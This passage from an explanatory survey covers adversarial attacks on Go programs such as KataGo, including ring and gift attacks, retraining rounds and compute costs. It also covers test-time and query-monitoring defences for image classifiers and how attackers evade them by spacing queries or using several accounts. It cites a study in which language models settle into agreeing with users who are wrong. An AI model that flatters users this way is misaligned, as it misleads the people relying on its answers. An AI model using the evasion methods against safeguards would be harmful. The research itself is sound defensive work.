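| Always charges 10 | For example, $a = 37$, $b = 3.5$ | 60 | 20 |
| Charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods | $a = 40$, $b = 3.33$ | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A seller who always charges 2 comes to believe that 10 would earn more, and one who always charges 10 comes to believe that 2 would. Only the mixture in the last row is stable, because the two prices then seem equally good. The seller keeps charging 10 once in 36 periods and keeps overestimating what that price earns.

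This mistake costs the seller only 1.3 per period on average, because demand doesn't respond to it. An opponent in a game would look for situations where the mistake does the most damage.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists in finite games under mild technical conditions, and that if the behaviour of players who learn this way settles, it settles on such an equilibrium. Jehiel's player, who pools situations into classes, is a special case.

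The weights $\sigma(x)$ matter because a player gets no evidence about actions it never takes. A Go program that never defends its rings gets no data on whether defending works. If every model available to it also gives all large rings the same chance of survival, whatever their liberties, it can only adjust that chance. Ordinary games would raise the estimate and repeated ring attacks would lower it, but the program still couldn't tell which ring needs defending.

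People can make the same kind of mistake. In another of the paper's examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. More ordinary results tend to follow unusually good or bad ones, so on average students do worse after praise and better after criticism. An instructor whose model leaves this out concludes that criticism works, and every new class seems to confirm it.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related concept to language models. In its theory, a model that confuses a user's approval with accuracy may settle into agreeing with users who are wrong, or alternate between agreeing with them and answering honestly. Xu, Qu and colleagues report that experiments on six model families matched the theory's predictions. But this match doesn't show that the models hold the beliefs the theory attributes to them.

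### Classifiers that adapt to each picture

Some defences adapt an image classification system at the time of use, either by altering the picture to remove a possible attack or by changing the classifier's internal settings. The correct label isn't available at that point, so the system has to optimise a substitute, such as another network's score for how natural the picture is.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine of these methods with attacks suited to each. The table gives the accuracy of five of them on CIFAR-10 pictures that were attacked with changes of up to 8/255.

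| Defence | Originally reported | Re-tested | Same classifier without adaptation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer designed to settle into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hand-designed correction of the picture | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hand-designed correction with random noise | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Clean-up by a generative network | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176× |
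| Clean-up using a self-supervised task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518× |

All nine defences were weaker than their papers reported. Four of them made an already robust classifier weaker. The generative network made an unprotected classifier more robust, but still far less robust than good classifiers trained on attacks.

One of the overestimates came from a flaw in the test, which reused attacks made for the classifier without the stable-state layer. The attack software returned the original picture whenever an attack failed, so most of the "attacked" pictures were unaltered.

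More recent work mostly uses CLIP, a model that labels a picture by matching it with short descriptions. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, flip and rotate each picture to make five copies, then measure how CLIP's internal representation differs between the original and each copy. If the differences point in nearly the same direction, the method treats the picture as attacked and shifts its representation along that direction. Across 13 sets of pictures, this raised average accuracy under a standard attack from 0.1% to 80.9%.

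Oddly, accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 60.2%. Su and Balogh suspected that the attack was revealing the correct label. A standard attack pushes a picture's representation directly away from the correct label, and the defence can estimate that direction and reverse it. In tests on six of the sets, accuracy rose from 81% to 89% when they allowed much larger alterations, and fell to 35% when the attack aimed at a particular wrong label instead. The defence therefore relied partly on the attack being predictable.

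An *adaptive attack*, developed with the defence in place, removes most of that advantage. On another selection of six sets, the strongest adaptive attack cut ATAC's accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2%. It cut the accuracy of a rival method, which alters the picture again to counter the attack, from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Newer defences also achieve high scores. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) raises CLIP's accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures from 0.6% to 60.7%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by only 2.2 points. But such scores depend heavily on what the attacker knows. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes a common test in which researchers prepare attacks against undefended CLIP and add the defence afterwards. This measures protection only against attackers who don't know about the defence. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claims to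 attacks prepared on a different model and calls defending against a fully informed attacker an open challenge.

Adapting can also create a weakness, because a system that updates itself on incoming pictures lets whoever supplies them influence the update. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) presents an attack on such systems.

### Watching for suspicious queries

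A defender can also look for signs of an attack across a series of queries instead of in a single picture. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier usually has to submit many slightly different versions of a picture and observe how the answers change. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this by keeping a history of past queries.

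A typical system reduces each picture to a compact fingerprint, compares it with the stored ones, and flags the query if any of them is closer than a set threshold. One such system, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

These systems work only as long as the attacker's queries follow a recognisable pattern. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that attackers can adjust the size and direction of each change to keep their queries just far enough apart to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues had already described attacks that disguise the queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that innocent users can also trigger the alarm, for example with stills from a security camera, which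 naturally look alike. It adds that an attacker with several accounts can avoid per-account limits.

Monitoring queries can stop an attacker from finding a blind spot, which may be enough for a service that keeps its model private. But the classifier still misclassifies the same images, and an attack prepared on another model may need only one query. The Go adversary trained against a downloaded copy of KataGo, so a Go server could not have detected its search for weaknesses.

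### Dropping a line that keeps losing

A player can stop falling for a trick without understanding it. Suppose a program has 20 ways to open a game, and a fixed trick beats five of them. If the program drops each opening that loses to the trick, the trick can beat it at most five times. The program needs only a record of its results to do this, and its evaluator may still rate those five openings as excellent.

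Dropping particular openings works here because the trick is fixed. If the attacker can build the ring elsewhere on the board or change the group inside it, the trick may also work against the other openings, and the program would then try all 20 without doing any better. It could try to avoid anything that resembles a ring, but it would have to recognise which resemblances matter. Pelrine adapted his attack to whatever KataGo played, so dropping particular openings would probably have delayed him only briefly.

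### Notes between games

Language models can keep written notes between games without any change to their weights. Cai, Guo and colleagues (*From Player to Master*, 2026) trained a separate model to write such notes for a fixed player. After each game, the note-writing model recorded a theory about the opponent, how well the evidence supported it, and advice for the next game.

In six-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, the player without notes won an average of 0.43 more rounds than it lost. With the trained notes, the margin rose to 3.28. In limit hold'em, the notes turned an average loss of 1.36 chips into a gain of 2.03. When the player was given the complete history of earlier games, its rock-paper-scissors margin fell to 0.02. The history contained all the facts, but the player still had to work out what they meant.

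The opponents in these experiments followed fixed strategies written by the researchers, so the notes helped the player exploit predictable choices. The experiments didn't test whether notes can correct a player that misreads its own position.

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, address the problem of identifying which moves are to blame for a loss. Their basic system marked every move of a lost game as bad, including the good ones. An improved version reviewed each move separately and regularly turned these reviews into general rules. They tested both on tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, where a draw is the best possible result. The small model GPT-5 nano drew 81.8% of its games with the basic system, 82.6% with the reviews and 86.8% with the reviews and rules, so most of this modest gain came from the rules.

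Notes can also preserve a misreading. Anthropic's language model Claude kept notes while playing a Pokémon video game. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that Claude deleted all its notes on a cave because it wrongly believed it had got through. *Research Notes*, an account of running several models on Pokémon Red, reports that letting them store permanent labels for places on the map brought an immediate but marginal benefit. A label stops a model from forgetting where a door is, but the model has to identify the door correctly first.

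Claude eventually finished Pokémon Red. *on getting unstuck* (2026) attributes this to gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and other skills across successive models, with some help from better tools. In *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes Anthropic's announcement that a later model, Fable 5, completed a Pokémon game from the screen images alone, without maps or navigation aids. Much of the progress thus came from new training between versions, and notes taken during a game had not been a substitute for that training.

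Feedback doesn't always correct a wrong idea either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, made by two models that have since been superseded. The models often identified the immediate effect of an action but drew false conclusions from it about how the game worked, and sometimes they failed to abandon a wrong idea.

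Some failures that look like misperception have a different cause. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that researchers could often read an opponent's strategy more accurately from a language model's internal activity than from the model's statements. Such a model already has useful information but doesn't reliably report it or act on it. Better instructions or notes might help, because the model doesn't have to learn a new distinction.

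### What a short explanation can do

In an *All Things Go* podcast conversation that Go Magic adapted into an article, David Wu says that people usually grasp the problem with rings soon after someone explains it, but neural networks don't seem to learn this way. One of his examples concerns eyes. An eye is *false* if the opponent can eventually force the player to fill it. As a rule of thumb, an eye in the middle of the board is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

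The rule fails for a group that forms a loop. In a shape called the *two-headed dragon*, both eyes look false, but the stones around them connect the long way round the loop, so the eyes are real and the group lives. People get this wrong at first too, but once they understand why the loop matters, they can apply the idea to loops of other sizes. Tseng and colleagues also consider it easy to tell novices how to defend against ring attacks.

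Nobody has compared people and networks on this under controlled conditions, and people have an advantage because they can count liberties stone by stone. But an explanation also identifies the cause by showing the player which feature of the position matters and why, whereas a lost game gives only the result. KataGo's network takes in only board positions and rule settings, so its developers have to convey the idea through training examples rather than explanations.

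## Does retraining remove the blind spots?

Retraining KataGo on positions it misjudged has corrected most of those specific errors. But whenever researchers trained a new attack against the improved program, they found more.

Wu was already using training examples to repair narrower weaknesses before the ring attack became known. When he noticed a kind of position that KataGo misjudged, he started a small share of its self-play games from such positions so that it would learn from playing them out. The Online-Go forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* says these positions usually came from professional games in which a human had found a better move than KataGo. The method improved KataGo's handling of ladders and a sharp corner opening called the flying dagger.

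Professional games contain too few large rings for this. Wu explained in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on the Life in 19x19 forum, that the adversary made examples much easier to generate. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from ring positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. At KataGo's recent rate of about 400,000 training games a week, 0.08% would be roughly 330 games.

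### Learning backwards from the capture

The network first learns to judge positions just before a ring is captured, because a search from there reaches the capture. Searches from a few moves earlier then reach positions the network now judges correctly, so it learns to judge those earlier positions too. In another Life in 19x19 thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reported that the early gains were mostly in positions close to the capture. He expected that an attacker who set the trap further ahead could still exploit KataGo.

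The Online-Go thread documents part of this process. In one position, the policy head's probability for the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. Under the search formula, a rise of this size means that search first tries the move after about one-fifteenth as many visits. In another position, search needed roughly 5,000 visits to find the correct move with one network and about 500 with the next. About 21 successive networks had already trained on rings by then. Wu thought the network first had to learn the steps that follow this move, such as continuing to fill the ring's liberties and recognising throughout that the ring could still die.

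### The attack returns

*Early adversarial training*, a web page by the team behind the attack, reports that by May 2023 KataGo could beat the original adversary without searching, winning 94.1% of 2,000 games. The team then continued training the adversary against this improved network. The new version won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, and 7 out of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

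The same thing happened with later networks. The figures in the table come from Tseng and colleagues, and compute is given in GPU-days (days on a single V100). Both later attacks started from the May 2023 adversary.

| KataGo network | Further training of the adversary | New attack's win rate at 4,096 visits | Whole attack as a share of KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 13% |
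| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 9% |

In between, KataGo had learned to handle the attacks it trained on. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the "continuous" ring attack (the December 2023 row) to its training. By May, the continuous attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift attack, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

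The win rates in the table depend partly on how well each adversary's training went, so their rise doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse. The "big" ring attack from 2024 beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against that network. The continuous attack had trained against a slightly earlier version, but it won just 27%. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training on rings had left fewer kinds of ring to exploit.

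### Three ways to define robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways.

A program is **human-robust** if it doesn't make losing mistakes that a person would avoid. To judge this, an all-knowing observer picks moments in the game and hands the decision to someone of ordinary skill, who gets no hindsight. If that person would consistently and deliberately do much better, the program isn't human-robust. The observer has to pick the moments because a person might not know when KataGo is about to make a mistake.

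None of the defended programs meets this standard. In the ring attacks that the researchers illustrate, an amateur who took over from the program could capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. Against the gift attack, the amateur could keep the two stones.

**Training-compute robustness** is the least computing needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate, without using more computing per move than the program does. If $C(\pi')$ is the cost of training adversary $\pi'$, the robustness of program $\pi$ at level $p$ is

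$$R_p(\pi) = \min \{\, C(\pi') : \pi' \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\}$$

Experiments can only set an upper limit on the minimum compute needed for a successful attack, because an attack that uses less may exist. For a 50% win rate, that minimum can't exceed the compute used to train the program itself, since the same compute could train an equal opponent, which would win half the games.

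**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relies on someone collecting positions by hand. Tseng and colleagues also tried a method that needs no Go expertise, in which the victim trains directly against the adversary. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original ring adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

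1. Freeze the adversary and train the victim. The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the improved victim and train the adversary against it.

The researchers chose this mixture after preliminary runs in which using less self-play data often made the victim worse at ordinary Go, and using more made it learn the defence too slowly.

Each new victim soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, but its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though all of them were weak players overall.

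When limited to 4 visits a move, the victims still often lost to the adversary they had just trained against. Their success with more visits therefore depended partly on search, and the network alone was still unreliable. In the ninth round, the victim's win rate at 300 visits stayed near 97% throughout training, while its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%. The researchers normally ended a round when the win rate levelled off, so they may have stopped some earlier rounds while the network was still improving.

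The final victim was largely safe from the eight retrained adversaries it had faced, but the ninth still beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained two adversaries, the atari and stalling attacks, without using any of the intermediate victims. These usually won at 512 visits but rarely at 4,096, which suggests that the defence made successful attacks harder to find when the victim searched heavily.

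The final victim was weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits. In principle, a Go program doesn't have to trade strength for robustness, since a perfect player would have both. The practice games against adversaries may not explain all of the lost strength, because the researchers had also switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play to simplify the experiment.

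### What each side spent

The attack cost more than the defence in every round.

| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

Overall, the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as the defence. The victim's task is easier because its training games repeatedly expose it to the weakness. The adversary starts each round losing almost every game and has to find a way to win. Its training games also take more computing as the victim searches more. Both sides could have used less computing. In round 4, the researchers think they could have skipped 420 GPU-days of the adversary's training, and in round 1 the victim stopped improving against the adversary after 14 of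 its 61 days.

The researchers state that the ninth adversary took only 26% as much computing as its victim. This seems to contradict these figures because it compares cumulative totals. Of the victim's 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 went to KataGo's original training, 282 to the nine rounds of defence, and most of the rest to the adversaries it practised against. The adversary's 7,337 GPU-days include all its earlier versions.

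Blocking a known attack therefore takes little work. Blocking attacks that nobody has found takes much more, because the developer first has to find them, and an outsider needs only one that the developer missed. The atari attack took 1,401 GPU-days in total, about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 used to harden the victim, counting the practice adversaries as part of the defence. After about 500 GPU-days, it was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits. The original attack had taken longer to become effective against the undefended KataGo.

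### Why one kind of ring teaches so little about others

All nine retrained adversaries attacked rings, but they set up different positions. The first kept a small living group inside the ring, and the second built a very large group there. Those in rounds 4 to 6 marked out territory and let the victim invade and surround part of it. In rounds 7 and 8, the inner group contained one or more *kos*, shapes in which the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth adversary settled on a small diamond.

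Tseng and colleagues believe that a person who knew how to beat one of these variations would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the victims had to learn to beat each one more or less separately.

In Go Magic's interview, Wu describes the number of possible cases as a "combinatorial explosion". A rough count shows how quickly the cases multiply. Suppose a ring fight depends on only six things:

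- whether the ring contains no eye, a small eye or a large eye (3 options)
- whether the inner group is dead, unsettled or alive (3)
- whether there is a ko (2)
- how many outside liberties the ring has, from 1 to 10 (10)
- how many outside liberties the surrounding wall has, from 1 to 10 (10)
- how many liberties the two share, from 0 to 4 (5)

This gives $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 10 \times 10 \times 5 = 9{,}000$ combinations, before counting the ring's shape and location or any other groups involved. A player who can count liberties correctly needs only a few rules to handle nearly all of them, but a network that learns them case by case needs examples from across the whole range. An adversary doesn't provide this range, because once it finds one kind of fight that wins, its training does little to push it toward others. Nine adversaries might therefore cover only a few dozen of the 9,000.

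KataGo generalises to some extent. In the same undated interview, Wu says that it now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. In the rough count, a network that judged 99% of the combinations correctly would still misjudge 90, and an attacker who can steer the game needs only one.

### The 2026 transformer networks

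KataGo has since changed its network design. Version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026, was the first to support transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than all of KataGo's earlier networks, according to its training site. The main training run received its first transformers on August 25. According to a September 15 post on the site, training was going well, but problems in training had probably left the new networks weaker than they should be. The run's highest-rated network now appears, from its name, to be a transformer.

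Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks on ring positions. Their high ratings don't show whether the blind spot remains, because the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. Those networks may share the blind spot, and nothing leads them to attack it. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's Go games, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights since it switched to the transformer, but doesn't mention rings.

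Earlier experiments with transformers had mixed results. A retrained ring adversary beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer in most games, while Ju and colleagues found that adding transformer blocks to a convolutional network made it more resistant to the original attack. KataGo's new networks also benefit from years of work on blind spots, which was still going on in 2025 according to the site's page *Extra Networks*. Its earlier networks also did well against old attacks but then lost to retrained adversaries, so a convincing test would have to train a new adversary against the transformers.

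### Image classifiers train on fresh attacks

Developers of robust image classifiers face a similar contest, but they can find attacks much more cheaply. In its standard form, adversarial training looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label and $L$ measures the network's error. The inner step looks for the most damaging alteration $\delta$ within the allowed limit $\varepsilon$. The outer step adjusts the network to reduce the error on the altered picture. Developers have full access to the network, so they can find a strong alteration in a few small steps and attack the current version again with every batch of pictures. Tseng and colleagues' victim faced nine different adversaries in its entire training, because each new one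 took hundreds of GPU-days.

Even this constant supply of fresh attacks doesn't remove the weakness. The top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, and that figure covers only alterations within the chosen limit. Go has no such limit, since an adversary can make any legal move.

### Training against a population

Training against only the latest opponent can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock switches to paper, then to scissors when the opponent adapts, and eventually back to rock. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by keeping every strategy found so far:

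1. Start with rock. The best response is paper, so add it.
2. With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium is always paper. The best response to this is scissors, so add it too.
3. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against this mixture, so the process stops.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might automatically discover strategies like the ring attack and train the system to resist them. They also point to work by Czempin and Gleave (2022) on training against a population of opponents, and to DeepNash, a program that approximates an equilibrium in Stratego. They didn't test any of these methods on Go.

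In the nine-round experiment, the victim kept its old training games and could still beat the earlier adversaries, so forgetting old defenses wasn't the main problem. It lost to variations it had never seen, which suggests that a population of adversaries would help mainly by supplying more of them. At the experiment's average of about 570 GPU-days per adversary, training a hundred would take about 57,000 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's entire training up to May 2024.

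Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation. One candidate is *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs a network's internal activity directly, without having to find a sequence of moves that causes the same error. They also recommend research into training methods that generalise better from a few examples.

KataGo's main networks misjudged many positions on the 9-by-9 board, so Wu spent a few months training a special network on a wide range of 9-by-9 positions, including large numbers that the main networks had got wrong. He told Go Magic that the network became much better but that many side variations still had questionable evaluations. According to KataGo's site, it will also have lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes accurately. A full-sized board has more than four times as many points, so similar training would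 have to cover far more positions.

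## How can one tell which weakness an exploit uses?

Either weakness can produce exactly the same moves, so an investigator can't identify it from a record of lost games. The investigator has to change one part of the contest, such as the opponent, the choice rule or the position, and keep the rest fixed. There are five useful ways to do this, but each can mislead, so a diagnosis is safer when at least two agree.

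### Give the system the position alone

The simplest test is to show the victim the position where it went wrong, with no opponent present, and check whether its judgement is correct. If it is still wrong, an opponent's knowledge of the victim's habits can't be the cause. KataGo still misjudges ring positions in this test, in some cases even with a billion visits.

The test requires a correct answer for comparison. In Go, an expert can often supply one, and in small games a computer can calculate it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) checks AlphaZero-style programs against exact solutions of Connect Four and Chomp, a simple game of removing squares from a grid. It finds that strong results can hide persistent failures to follow the exact line that perfect play requires.

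Where nobody knows the right answer, an investigator can still check whether a system's answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write such a check as

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

Here $f$ is the system's judgement, $P$ is a relation between the inputs, and $Q$ is a relation that must hold between the correct answers whenever $P$ holds. For example, if two chess positions are the same except that White and Black have swapped places, the player to move must have the same chances in both. A violation proves that at least one judgement is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

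One study applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, using 400 steps of search per position. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

| What should leave the evaluation unchanged | Positions | Differ by more than 0.1 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
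| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large failures are rare but can decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after the move it recommended, which allowed White to force checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. No opponent was predicting the program's moves, so these errors came from misjudging positions rather than from being predictable.

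An artificial position can produce errors that would never occur in a game. Wang and colleagues make this objection to work by Lan and colleagues (2022), who made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two moves to a position. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and the altered history implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. The rotated chess boards have a similar problem because positions without pawns are rare in master play. A position from a game that the victim actually lost, with its real history, is therefore a better test. Even then, the test shows only that the victim misjudges the position, and the exploit may also depend on something else.

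### Randomise among near-equal choices

An exploit that depends on knowing the victim's exact move should fail when the victim chooses at random among the moves it rates about equal.

KataGo randomises its moves a little. Tseng and colleagues list their victims' *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is, as 0.5 early in the game and 0.1 later. In the standard scheme, the probability of playing a move with $n$ visits is proportional to $n^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. If two moves have 60 and 40 visits, the program plays the first 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1. The ring attack works despite this randomness. That is only weak evidence that the attack doesn't depend on predictability, because there is so little randomness late in the game.

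More randomness could reduce losses without improving the program's judgement. When KataGo's estimated chance of winning is close to 100%, it rates many moves about equally. Suppose that on each turn it picks at random among 100 such moves, one of which would save its ring for good, and that this move stays available for 50 turns. It would play the move in $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%, of games, even if its ratings never reflected the danger. Randomising can also fail for an unrelated reason if the system's ratings are so poor that varying its moves adds new mistakes.

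A fairer test lets the attacker retrain after the victim starts randomising its choices. If predictability was the only weakness and the victim now mixes its choices correctly, the retrained attacker gains nothing. If the randomness only disrupted the old attack, the retrained attacker may find another way to cause the same misjudgement.

### Change the feature that decides the outcome

One test changes a detail that reverses the correct answer and checks whether the system's judgement changes too. If it doesn't, the system has a representational blind spot. The clearest example is the superko setting that KataGo's network ignored in the gift attack. The test can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the single stone that breaks a ring, and check whether the judgement stays the same.

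An edit usually changes more than one thing, so the investigator needs a control in which the same kind of edit should have no effect. The result also depends on which part of the system is tested. For example, KataGo's network alone fails on superko, but the network and search together can succeed.

### Hide the opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the victim can't see its attacker. They used two-player contests between simulated robots, including a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

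The victims had learned through self-play against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The researchers froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. The adversary could see the victim's actions but not its network's weights, and its reward depended only on the result of the contest.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never learned to block. It fell and lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary also never stood up in the penalty shoot-out.

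To test whether seeing the adversary caused the runner's falls, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant value typical of the start of a contest. They then ran the same adversary against this blinded runner.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

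When the runner could not see its opponent, it did much worse against a normal opponent, because it needs to see that opponent to avoid it, but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The trend was similar in the other games. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes, not by physically blocking it. Gleave and colleagues contrast this with an ideal reasoner, for whom extra information never lowers the expected result.

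Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the falls. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, though they won 30% to 50% in the penalty shoot-out. The adversary also pushed the victim's internal activity further from its normal range than random movement did.

The attack was less reliable when the adversary had less freedom. In sumo between humanoid robots, a robot that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of contests, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of contests, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots, where 15 numbers describe its position instead of 24. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that victims are more vulnerable when the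 attacker controls more of what they observe.

Hiding the opponent can also stop an exploit that involves no misperception. Suppose a goalkeeper always dives the way the kicker looks, so the kicker looks left and shoots right. The trick works even though the goalkeeper sees the kicker correctly, and a blindfold would stop it. In You Shall Not Pass, this explanation is less plausible because the blocker has no hidden intention for the runner to guess. The blocker is lying on the ground, and the runner only has to keep running. The test still doesn't show whether the runner's network misreads the blocker's pose or reads it correctly and responds badly. The test can't be used in Go because hiding the opponent's stones would change the position.

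Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against normal opponents. One retrained against both kept most of that ability, but the normal opponent now won 57% of the time. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which won at least as often as the original ones had. The new adversaries lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, so they relied on physical contact and no longer only on confusing it. The researchers take this as a sign that retraining gives some protection against confusion.

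### Try the exploit on other systems

An exploit that depends on one program's habits should fail against a program with different habits, but an exploit of a misjudgement that both programs share may still work. Wang and colleagues tested the ring adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, on two separately trained Go programs, Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF OpenGo at 80,000. At these settings, both programs usually beat KataGo at 128 visits, a level at which KataGo is superhuman.

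The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but only 8 of 132 (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. When Wu gave Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo ring positions, however, both misjudged them about as badly as KataGo does, so the low win rates don't show that the blind spot is mostly KataGo's own. Pelrine also used a ring attack to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He had set up the group inside the ring by move 61 and finished surrounding the ring by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved its stones by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't and resigned after move 199.

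A likely reason for the adversary's low win rate is that its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, while the other programs often chose different moves. Pelrine could adapt to those moves. Even a few wins are significant, because the adversary loses to amateurs and the best human players almost never beat these programs.

Attacks can also fail to transfer between versions of KataGo that share a weakness. When KataGo played without search, the pass adversary won almost every game against the strongest network but only about 22% against a network from a quarter of the way through training. Yet the older network was even easier to trick into passing, as it lost every game to the hand-written program that plays near the edge. The pass adversary had become too specialised in the newer network's moves. Similarly, Tseng and colleagues found that the gift adversary won mainly against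 recent networks, but Wu found that older ones misjudged the same positions.

A still earlier KataGo network resisted the ring adversary for a different reason. The research team's Go expert concluded from its games that it plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, and that some of these happen to save the ring, so it loses less often without evaluating the position any better.

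Successful transfer doesn't prove a shared blind spot either. Always playing paper beats any two bots that play rock too often, even if different people wrote them. Altered images that fool one classifier often fool others, and a shared strategy can't be the cause there. Because a shared strategy is possible in games, a transfer result there needs support from a test on the positions.

### When a correct internal board does not help

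One could also try to read a system's picture of its situation from its internal activity, but work on chess suggests this is harder than it sounds. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 language models on written lists of chess moves, without giving them the board as input. To continue every game legally, a model would have to keep track of the pieces in some way. The models with the most training data seemed to do this well, producing legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

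The researchers then had attackers play White against the models. An attacker could make only legal moves, and it succeeded if the model replied with an illegal one. Two of the attacks aimed at different targets:

- The **illegal-move attack** tries each legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.
- The **board-error attack** uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the piece on each square from the model's internal activity. It picks the move that makes the probe's board most wrong.

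The table gives the success rates against models trained only to predict the next part of a move list. The last two rows are for the same model, but in the last row each game starts with 30 random legal moves by each side. The approximate figures come from differences that the researchers report.

| Training games | Illegal-move attack | Board-error attack | Random legal moves |
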